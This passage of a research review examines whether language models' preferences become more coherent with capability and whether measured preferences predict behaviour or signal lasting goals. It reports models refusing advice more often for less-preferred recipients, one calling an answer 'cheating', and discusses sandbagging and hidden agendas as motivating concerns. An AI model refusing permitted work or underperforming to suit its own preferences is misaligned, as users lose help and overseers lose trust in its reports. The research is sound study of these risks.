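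Wang and colleagues still prefer the full sample because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever its cause. Such cycles could lose a model money, since a trader who knew that it favored whichever option came first could list each unfavorable swap first and lead the model around a cycle, collecting a penny on the way. But a researcher could remove many of these cycles by asking every question in both orders, without changing what the model prefers. The forecasts about advanced AI also concern aims that a system would pursue regardless of the order of its options.

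Excluding the biased models is a crude correction. If capability reduces position bias, and weaker bias reduces cycles, this exclusion discards part of a real effect of capability. Counting cycles after order averaging would remove the bias while keeping all 20 models. The strength scores already exclude position bias and also rise with capability, so position bias can't be the whole explanation. However, strength would also rise if more capable models made fewer random errors.

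Reasoning also complicates the comparison. Position bias on questions averaged 94 Elo points among the 11 models that reason always or adaptively, and 230 among the nine that never do. On occupational tasks, the averages were 101 and 417. All six models excluded from the question analysis answer without reasoning. The six least capable models in the full sample also never reason, while the six most capable all can, so part of the trend may be a difference between answering with and without reasoning. Wang and colleagues separated reasoning from non-reasoning models when they studied tedium aversion, but not when they studied cycles.

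When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, position bias grew in all four and also switched direction in one. For Llama 3.1 8B, listing an option first multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.2 without an explanation and by about 14 with one. The weaker bias of the reasoning models in Wang and colleagues' sample may therefore come more from their training than from the reasoning they write.

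### Related models, release dates and training

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 11 of the 20 models in that sample, and models from one developer often share data and training methods. If the 20 models carried only as much information as ten independent ones, one per developer, the 95 percent interval around −0.67 would widen to about −0.91 to −0.07. Under this pessimistic assumption, the trend would still be negative but could be very weak.

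One partial check is to leave out each developer's models in turn. Wang and colleagues did this for tedium aversion and found that the correlation with capability was weakest, at 0.49 ($p = 0.05$), without the Gemini models. The same check on cycle rates would show whether a single developer accounts for much of that trend.

Release date predicts the cycle rate about as well as capability does, with a correlation of −0.69. Newer models tend to be more capable, but they have also had different and often longer training after the initial text-prediction stage, and more of them are reasoning models. Wang and colleagues explicitly decline to name any of these variables as the cause. Parameter count is also confounded with release date whenever the larger models in a sample are newer, and even models of the same generation may differ in how much training they had.

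Training can change consistency while size stays fixed. Ajayi and colleagues' low score for a base model suggests this, though their scoring probably caused part of that gap. Buchanan and Foster provide a cleaner example. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios with almost no regard for risk, then measured two kinds of consistency on a scale from 0 to 1. The first was whether the model treated two identical portfolios alike. The second was independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when a clearly worse third option is added.

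The first version scored 0.61 and 0.36. The revised training penalized reactions to position and to irrelevant options and used more examples, and the scores rose to 0.99 and 0.95. All this training concerned portfolios, so it probably did not make the model more capable in general.

### Scores near their limits

A saturated benchmark like MMLU can also distort a correlation. Models near the maximum get nearly the same score even when their abilities differ. The plot then hides any trend among them, and the correlation depends mostly on how they differ from weaker models. Adding current models to Mazeika and colleagues' plots would therefore not show whether their trend continues.

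When a model makes few errors, its cycle rate depends heavily on which errors they are. Wang and colleagues got their 2,400 triads per model from 20 sets of ten questions, so each pair of questions belongs to eight triads. If a model's only error is choosing the worst question in a set over the best, that answer creates eight cycles, and the model's cycle rate is 0.33 percent. If its only error is swapping two questions that are next to each other in its ranking, it creates no cycles, and the rate is zero.

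The researchers also plotted cycle rates on a logarithmic scale, where the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 percent is as wide as the gap between 10 and 20 percent. One or two answers could therefore noticeably move a model with very few cycles on the plot. Using more closely matched options, or asking about each pair repeatedly, would make the most consistent models easier to distinguish.

### Other tests of consistency

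Economists tested language models for consistency before the current debate began. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo divide 100 points between two goods at changing prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, payments now and later, payments to oneself and to someone else, or meat and tomatoes. Each series of 25 choices received a consistency score. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits all 25 choices, and a score of 0.95 means that the contradictions disappear if each budget is treated as 5 percent smaller.

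GPT-3.5-Turbo's consistency scores averaged 0.997–0.999 in the four versions of the task, while people's averaged 0.963–0.985. But the model's averages fell to 0.78–0.91 when it had to pick from 11 listed options, and to 0.70–0.90 when the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point. A model that is weak by current standards could therefore be almost perfectly consistent in a favorable format. This kind of consistency takes little ability, since anyone who always spends half the points on each good would score 1.

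*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) found that scores rose strongly with model size on multiple-choice questions covering 49 elements of rational decision-making, such as maximizing expected utility and ignoring sunk costs. Of the 14 models tested, from Llama 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, those with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing, and GPT-4 Turbo did best throughout. However, each question had one correct answer, so the test measures whether a model can work out what a rational agent would do. That is a capability, and it is weak evidence of whether the model's own preferences are coherent.

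*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* is a more recent test, and its main choices, between risk and return, have no correct answers. Its 12 models include five pairs, and each pair has a smaller or weaker model and a larger or stronger one from the same developer.

| Models compared | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 |
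| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B | 0.986 and 0.968 | 0.327 and 0.122 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 and 1.000 | 0.498 and 0.503 |

Transitivity is higher in the stronger model in three pairs, equal in one and lower in one. (The study's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its results table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.) Buchanan and Foster score only triads in which the first two choices already form a chain, so random answers would pass half the time. They also correct for position bias, and for open-weight models they read the choice probabilities directly, which removes random variation between replies. With these methods, even models with eight or nine billion parameters score close to perfect. This would fit with many of the cycles in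 other studies having come from noise, but the scores may also be high because portfolios are easier to compare than unrelated outcomes.

Wording affects transitivity about as much as size does. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios in a compact table, Ministral 3 8B's score fell from 0.994 to 0.893.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is lower in the stronger model in four of the five pairs. Greater decisiveness may explain part of this. The researchers trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but to be increasingly decisive. All three were perfectly transitive, yet independence fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then to 0.50. The larger model is also more decisive in the three open-weight pairs. Decisiveness can't explain the GPT-4o pair, where the stronger model is slightly less decisive. Greater decisiveness can reduce accidental cycles while lowering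 independence, another standard measure of coherence.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found no dependable rise in belief stability with model size. They took statements that a model treats as true, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and combined each with other statements that the model doesn't reject. A belief's stability is the share of those combinations in which the model's support for it stays above a threshold. They estimated support from the activations of 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

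Among the smaller models, belief stability tended to rise with size for statements about cities and medicines, but hardly at all for word definitions. Neither parameter count nor number of layers predicted it consistently. Topic mattered more: average stability was typically 0.88 for cities and about 0.7 for medicines and word definitions. Stability was higher in the instruction-tuned version than in its base model in 28 of 36 comparisons. Dies and colleagues conclude that stability doesn't simply increase with capability.

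That conclusion goes a little beyond the data, which compare models by size and not by benchmark scores. Stable beliefs also differ from transitive preferences, since a model could have unstable beliefs about medicines and still rank jobs consistently. The results are most useful as evidence that a plausible measure of consistency can depend on training and topic but not on model size.

### Tests of newer models

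The newest models in the evidence for a capability trend are GPT 5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in Wang and colleagues' sample. Researchers have tested later models on narrower questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.7 in a study of delayed payments, and Ford and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in a study of prices. Neither study extends the trend in cycle rates, because both measured other kinds of consistency.

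Developers also report preferences in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on task preferences. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that section, Anthropic had models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with task difficulty of any model tested. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that call for more autonomy.

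These results show what the model prefers but don't measure how coherent its preferences are. A model could favor hard tasks on average and still have many preference cycles among tasks of similar difficulty. The summary gives no cycle rate or held-out accuracy, but researchers could compute both from pairwise choices like these if the pairs overlap enough to form triads.

Anthropic has since published a card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* discusses the card for their successors and describes Fable 5.1 as clearly the most capable public model when it came out. Comparing Fable 5.1 with older models on the same preference questions would be a simple way to see whether the trend continues, as long as the older models don't already score near the limit.

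### How to separate the causes

A better experiment would vary size, training and reasoning separately. It could use an open model family with several sizes trained on the same data, and test each size as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after training to reason. Each model would choose between pairs drawn from the same 50 options, giving 20 replies per pair, half in each order, with varied labels and wording. Base models often don't follow instructions, so researchers would need one scoring method that works for every version, such as comparing the probabilities of the two answers.

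The experiment would also need a control ranking that is identical for every model. For example, researchers could train each model to learn the same arbitrary order of 50 invented objects, check that it had learned the order, and then ask which of two objects ranks higher. If larger models produced fewer cycles here too, the improvement would come from applying a ranking more reliably, since the ranking itself would be the same. The possible causes predict different results:

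| Cause of the trend | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fewer random errors | Cycles fall with size on both rankings, and few remain at any size after pooling |
| Weaker position bias | Cycles fall with size in single replies, but not after averaging over both orders |
| Different training | Cycles fall between training stages, but not with size within a stage |
| Better-ordered preferences | Cycles in pooled choices fall with size within each stage, and by more than on the control ranking |

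More than one cause could contribute to the trend, so researchers should also compare models at equal levels of noise. They could add random errors to a large model's answers until its repeated replies disagreed as often as a small model's. If the large model still had fewer cycles than the small one on equally close pairs, its preferences would probably be better ordered.

Asking about 1,225 pairs 20 times each would require 24,500 short answers from every version. That is affordable, given that Wang and colleagues spent about \$800 on all their model calls. The experiment would be harder to run on the most capable models, because their developers rarely release versions from earlier in training.

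## Whether measured preferences guide behaviour and reveal lasting goals

Even if capability makes a model's preferences more coherent, a well-fitted ranking may not show what the model will pursue. A person can rank charities consistently in a survey and never give to any of them. Researchers have tested whether measured preferences predict what models do next, and found that they predict fairly well which option a model recommends or picks but predict little about how well it then does a task. None of this research shows a model carrying out a plan to get what it prefers.

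### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman asked whether a model does better work when success would bring about something it prefers. They used the rankings they had fitted for seven models, which predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They gave the same models four writing tasks: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English.

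Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund an intervention if the model's entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether the intervention came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. In an example from Ackerman's post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the model argues for replacing street parking with bike lanes, and a win would save 60 giant pandas.

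Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the interventions. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice.

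| First version | Second version | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort worked in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. The interval in the first row includes average advantages of up to 3.6 points over chance, compared with almost 27 points for the plea.

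Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger advantages. The models had room to improve, because the plea had produced better entries than the ordinary prompt, while entries written for preferred outcomes were no better than the ordinary ones. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

The plea is an imperfect comparison because it is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. It shows that the judges can detect better writing, but not that an incentive could have produced it. The example prompt also tells the model to focus solely on the essay topic, so an obedient model would ignore the pandas even if it cared about them.

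The last row of the table shows that some consequences did affect the models' writing. When winning would fund something like bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, they wrote worse entries, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because they are generally harmful and did not measure where each model ranked them, but most models would probably rank them near the bottom. If so, the experiment found that only very bad outcomes changed how well the models wrote. Ackerman reports a hint of the same effect within the fitted rankings. At the widest utility gaps, the preferred side won more often, but only for government policies, apparently because the models wrote worse for policies they ranked low. Both results could come from training against harmful requests rather than a desire to prevent the outcome.

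One reader commenting on the post suspected that the models recognized the competition as fake. Ackerman answered that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and had an effect, and that the models took the scenario at face value in their written reasoning much more often than they expressed doubt. Another reader asked how people would behave. The researchers had no human comparison, and it is not obvious that people would write a better 300-word essay for pandas than for a cause they liked less.

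The result also covers only tasks on which models perform below their best by default. Strongly urging models to try hard did not raise their scores on three standard benchmarks of science, mathematics and coding, so the researchers could not use these benchmarks to test incentives. They did not test the latest frontier models, because of the cost.

### Where preferences do predict behavior

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a stronger link between preferences and behavior when the behavior was giving advice. They measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, using two independent methods that agreed closely. Simulated users then asked the models for donation advice. In other tests, the models worked on tasks that would supposedly earn a donation for one of the recipients. Nobody told the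 models to act on their preferences.

| Behavior | Models whose behavior matched their preferences | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a recipient | 5 of 5 | Very strong correlation |
| Refusing to give donation advice | 5 of 5 | More refusals for less-preferred recipients |
| Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 2 of 5 (1 showed the reverse) | Under 1 percentage point |
| Refusing yes-or-no questions | 1 of 3 (1 showed the reverse) | Rank correlation of 0.69 |
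| Success on multi-step tasks with tools | 0 of 5 | No significant difference |

The yes-or-no questions came from the BoolQ benchmark. In one of the two models that favored preferred recipients, accuracy rose from 88.9 to 89.5 percent, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The researchers had decided in advance to count an effect in two models as weak evidence.

The strong result for advice is less surprising because asking a model which charity to recommend is close to asking which one it prefers. The result still matters to users, who can't see that a refusal may depend on who would benefit. When the money would go to a less preferred recipient, one model was more likely to say that answering a question would be cheating.

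The multi-step tests are weak evidence of no effect. They covered only the five most and five least preferred recipients for each model, with 69 tasks and five attempts at each combination, so they could easily have missed a small difference. Slama and colleagues give two possible reasons why preferences might affect advice but not performance. Training to be helpful may override a model's preferences when it works for a user, or the preferences may be associations learned from text that never had much influence on behavior. The first explanation is more worrying, because the preferences could then resurface in ambiguous situations or after weaker training. In a revised abstract, Slama and colleagues say they did not measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), although concern about it motivated the study.

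Preferences also predict which tasks models choose. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate conversations, each model chose between two tasks and carried out its choice. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that models have fairly orderly preferences among tasks they must then start.

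The ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, at 0.33 to 0.41. The apparent conflict with Zhou and Ackerman may arise because the rated tasks differed from one another, whereas the essay experiment kept the task the same and changed only what success would bring. Models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion, which no model could do well in one reply. Ackerman suggests that such ratings may partly be forecasts of performance.

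Nahum and colleagues also tried changing the models' motivation. Promising a \$1,000 reward raised the ratings and made models choose a task more often, but motivating messages did not consistently improve the work. Telling a model that the task was meaningless reliably made its work worse. In both studies, discouraging or harmful text lowered quality more reliably than an attractive outcome raised it.

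### General values and particular choices

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares what models endorse in general with what they choose in specific cases, following each of 23 general questions with concrete scenarios. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the probability of following a given principle changed by about 0.36 on average. Some of these changes are not contradictions, since a model can consistently accept killing one person to save five and object to killing two. In another case, the general question is about what people look for in a partner, but in the scenario the model has to play Peter and say whom he likes.

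*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) scored how well models' stated values matched their actions. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly scored below 0.25, and the highest score was GPT-4o-mini's 0.653. Both models are now old.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten newer models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The models then chose among actions that expressed different values in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit. A model's two sets of results correlated at only 0.32 on average, compared with 0.41 for human participants. Yet the models' choices in the situations correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00, and the average human choices matched them almost as closely. The way the options were written may explain much of this. If actions meant to express one value are usually better advice than those meant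 to express another, any sensible adviser will tend to pick them, whatever their own values.

Broad questionnaires could also be the wrong way to test whether self-reports predict behavior. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a gambling game, and then had them perform the tasks. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, but stated intentions correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average across three of the four tasks when both parts took place in one conversation. That correlation is within the usual range for people.

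The fourth task measured implicit bias, and the correlation was −0.59. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to give more stereotyped answers. Psychologists see a similar reversal in people, and Kocielnik and colleagues treat it as the expected result. The negative correlation shows that a self-report can predict behaviour without describing it correctly.

When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour held for honesty and implicit bias but broke down for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions. The models' sycophantic behaviour was not consistent from one conversation to the next, so no self-report could have predicted it. Assigning personas made the self-reports more consistent but did not restore the link. A lasting goal would have to persist across conversations,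 so agreement between self-reports and behaviour within one conversation is weak evidence of one.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a 300-item questionnaire about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests, instead of human personality traits. The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions matched their behavior on only one trait, wordiness.

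### Inferring preferences from decisions

Researchers can also ignore what a model reports about itself and work backward from its decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, for example two drugs, that differed on four attributes such as safety and efficacy. They estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and these weights predicted 80.4 percent of new choices. When the models named the attribute that had mattered most, they agreed with the fitted weights only about 61 percent of the time. So a model's choices can follow a regular pattern that the model describes only roughly. (When two attributes matter almost equally, naming the second one is not much of a mistake.)

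Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did something similar for medical decisions. A model read a patient's details and diagnosed illness, diagnosed no illness, or deferred. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability $p$ that the patient was ill. Each decision has an expected cost:

$$\text{ill: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{not ill: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

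$c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. Suppose these are 1, 4 and 0.5. If the probability of illness is 0.3, diagnosing illness has an expected cost of 0.7, diagnosing no illness 1.2 and deferring 0.5, so the model should defer. At 0.6, the expected cost of diagnosing illness falls to 0.4, making it the best choice. Yamin and colleagues worked backward from each model's decisions to the costs that best explained them. They also prompted the models for their costs directly. The table shows how many decisions each set of costs reproduced.

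| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs have a built-in advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions and seem to have scored them on the same cases. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and a very low cost of deferring easily reproduces that pattern.

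Yamin and colleagues ran a better test by telling the models to use particular costs. They used the fitted costs to predict how much each instruction would improve decisions, and the predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. The models usually moved toward the costs they had been told to use, but many stopped short or overshot, and some moved the wrong way.

The last column shows that adding a model's own probability estimate to the prompt changed its decisions, even though the estimate should have told it nothing new. The decisions became more regular, but the models also deferred less, as though deferring had become more costly. The fitted costs therefore describe a model's response to one kind of prompt and can change when the prompt includes a number the model produced itself.

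Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared preferences from 15 choice tests, ten of them established and five of their own design, with preferences inferred from three games. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played against a scripted partner. The games involved contributing to a shared fund, preventing a collective loss and drawing on a limited resource. Apart from a scale factor, the researchers assumed this utility function:

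$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

$X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ is its partner's payoff and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weights $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ measure how strongly money, equality and the environment affect the model's choices. The altruism share $\theta_a$ runs from 0 for a model that gives weight only to its own payoff to 1 for a model that gives weight only to its partner's.

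For example, suppose that contributing one token to the fund returns 0.4 to the model and gives 0.8 to its partner, so the model has a net loss of 0.6. If the model cares only about money and weighs both players' payoffs equally, contributing changes its utility by 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, so it contributes. If it gives its partner's payoff no weight, the change is −0.6, and it keeps the token.

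On the choice tests, all three models weighed their own money and their partner's about equally, but in every game their altruism was close to zero. Their concern for the environment was also lower in the games, though by how much depended on the model and the game. These effects appeared without persona instructions, so they can't come from a model playing an assigned character. In the final round, the models' choices also earned them more money than expected from the tests. That round has no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain the gap.

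Prediction from one game to another worked better. When Abels and colleagues fitted their model to one game and used it to predict choices in another, it was usually at least as accurate as a perfect planner following the persona instructions. However, both games used the same persona instructions, which would make the choices more alike even if the language model had no stable preferences. Without personas, the clearest common feature was low altruism, but the game format itself might lead a language model to play for its own score. The researchers could not check this because they used only one wording for each game.

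### From consistent answers to a lasting goal

In arguments about advanced AI, a goal is something a system would keep across conversations and jobs and would act to achieve. Inferring such a goal from measured coherence in a model's answers takes five steps, and there is less evidence for the later ones.

| Step | What researchers would need to find | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consistent answers in one format | One ranking predicts new pairs | Strong for recent models (Mazeika and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman) |
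| 2. One ranking across formats | Different ways of asking give the same order | Close agreement in one study (Slama and colleagues), weaker in others |
| 3. The same ranking across tasks and personas | The order survives a change of job or character | Mostly negative for detailed rankings (Abels and colleagues, Gilg and colleagues) |
| 4. Choices that serve the ranking | The model acts in ways that favor what it ranks highly | Positive for advice and task choice, largely negative for quality of work |
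| 5. Plans that pursue it over time | The model takes a series of steps toward the outcome and adapts when something blocks it | Not tested in these studies |

A study can reach a later step without passing an earlier one. The donation experiments reach the fourth step within a single setting. They give evidence of a preference that affects behavior in that setting, but they do not show that the same models would favor the same charities while writing code or playing a character.

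For the fifth step, a model that prefers saving pandas would have to do something like steer a long project toward a conservation charity over many sessions, and look for another route if the first was blocked. Slama and colleagues state that they did not examine hidden agendas, resistance to override or actions taken as a means to another end. The games come a little closer to testing this, since they last up to five rounds and an early choice can bring a benefit later. But that is still short, and the preferences that best explained the models' choices changed from one game to another.

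### One model with two rankings

Suppose a model has three goals in its work: protecting privacy, saving money and saving time. It ranks them in that order when it gives advice and in the reverse order when it writes code.

| Pair | Choice when advising | Choice when coding | Both settings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy or money | Privacy | Money | 50–50 |
| Money or time | Money | Time | 50–50 |
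| Privacy or time | Privacy | Time | 50–50 |

A researcher who tests only advice or only coding will find perfectly transitive preferences of the greatest possible strength. But no single ranking of the three outcomes fits both settings, because it would have to place privacy both above and below money. The ranking from the advice test wrongly predicts every coding choice. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both settings would make the model look indifferent, although it has strong preferences in each.

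One reply is that the setting is part of the outcome. Privacy in advice and privacy in a program are then different outcomes, so there are six outcomes in total and the choices don't conflict. This is a legitimate description. A single utility function could cover everything the model does by giving privacy, money and time the values 3, 2 and 1 when advising and 1, 2 and 3 when coding.

The drawback is that the theory predicts much less. In each setting, answers to three pairs can form eight patterns, six of which have no cycle. The number of patterns each theory allows grows very differently as researchers add settings.

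| Settings | Possible patterns | Allowed by one ranking | Allowed by a separate ranking in each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 64 | 6 | 36 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 6 | 7,776 |

If one ranking holds in every setting, a researcher who has seen the model give advice can predict all three of its choices in an untested setting. If each setting has its own ranking, as in this reply, the researcher can predict only that the choices there won't form a cycle. Safety researchers want the fuller predictions because they can't test every situation in advance. If every occasion counts as a new setting, the reply is consistent with any behavior.

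A rule for how the setting changes the ranking would recover some of the lost predictions. For example, the model might put privacy first whenever the data belong to someone other than the user. A researcher could test that rule in a third setting, such as drafting emails. If it holds there, the model has one coherent set of preferences that depend predictably on the situation.

The two opposite rankings could also serve one stable, more general goal. The model may have learned that people asking for advice want caution and that programmers want speed, and it may be trying to give each group what it wants. Disagreement across settings therefore doesn't prove that a model has no goals, but it does mean that the measured ranking of privacy, money and time is not the goal. A researcher who treated it as the goal would make bad predictions.

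### The case for treating coherence as evidence of goals

Rising coherence can still be evidence of emerging goals without proving that they exist. A system that pursues an outcome across many situations has to rank it fairly consistently, and the weakest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study did not rank outcomes consistently even within one format. If more capable models do, they meet one condition for lasting goals that weaker models did not.

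Coherent answers are weaker evidence of lasting goals if models without such goals often give them too. Suppose there is initially a 10 percent chance that a model has lasting goals, and that a model with such goals would give coherent answers 90 percent of the time. Coherent answers then raise the chance of goals to only about 14 percent if a model without them would answer coherently 60 percent of the time, and to 33 percent if it would do so 20 percent of the time. Models learn from text in which people broadly agree that cures are good and asteroid strikes are bad, so for outcomes like these the 60 percent figure seems more plausible. Coherence is stronger evidence of goals when neither common opinion nor developers' aims would explain the preferences, as with the growing dislike of tedious work that Wang and colleagues found.

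The pattern of positive and negative results also fits this case better than it first appears. A model trained to do its best for every user has little freedom to write a worse essay because it dislikes the sponsor's cause. It has more freedom when it recommends a charity, declines a request or picks between two tasks, and there its preferences do predict its behavior. If helpfulness training limits how much preferences affect behavior, as Slama and colleagues suggest it may, the effect should be smallest in experiments that measure the quality of a model's work.

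This explanation is hard to test because it can account for almost any negative result, and a rival explanation fits the same evidence. A model that has only learned which charities people admire would also recommend those charities and write equally good essays for all of them. Comparing models of different capability would help more. If coherent preferences are the beginning of goals, their influence on behavior should grow as models improve, along with the consistency of the answers. Slama and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also note that larger models might become more coherent without acting more strongly on their preferences, and they leave the question to future research.
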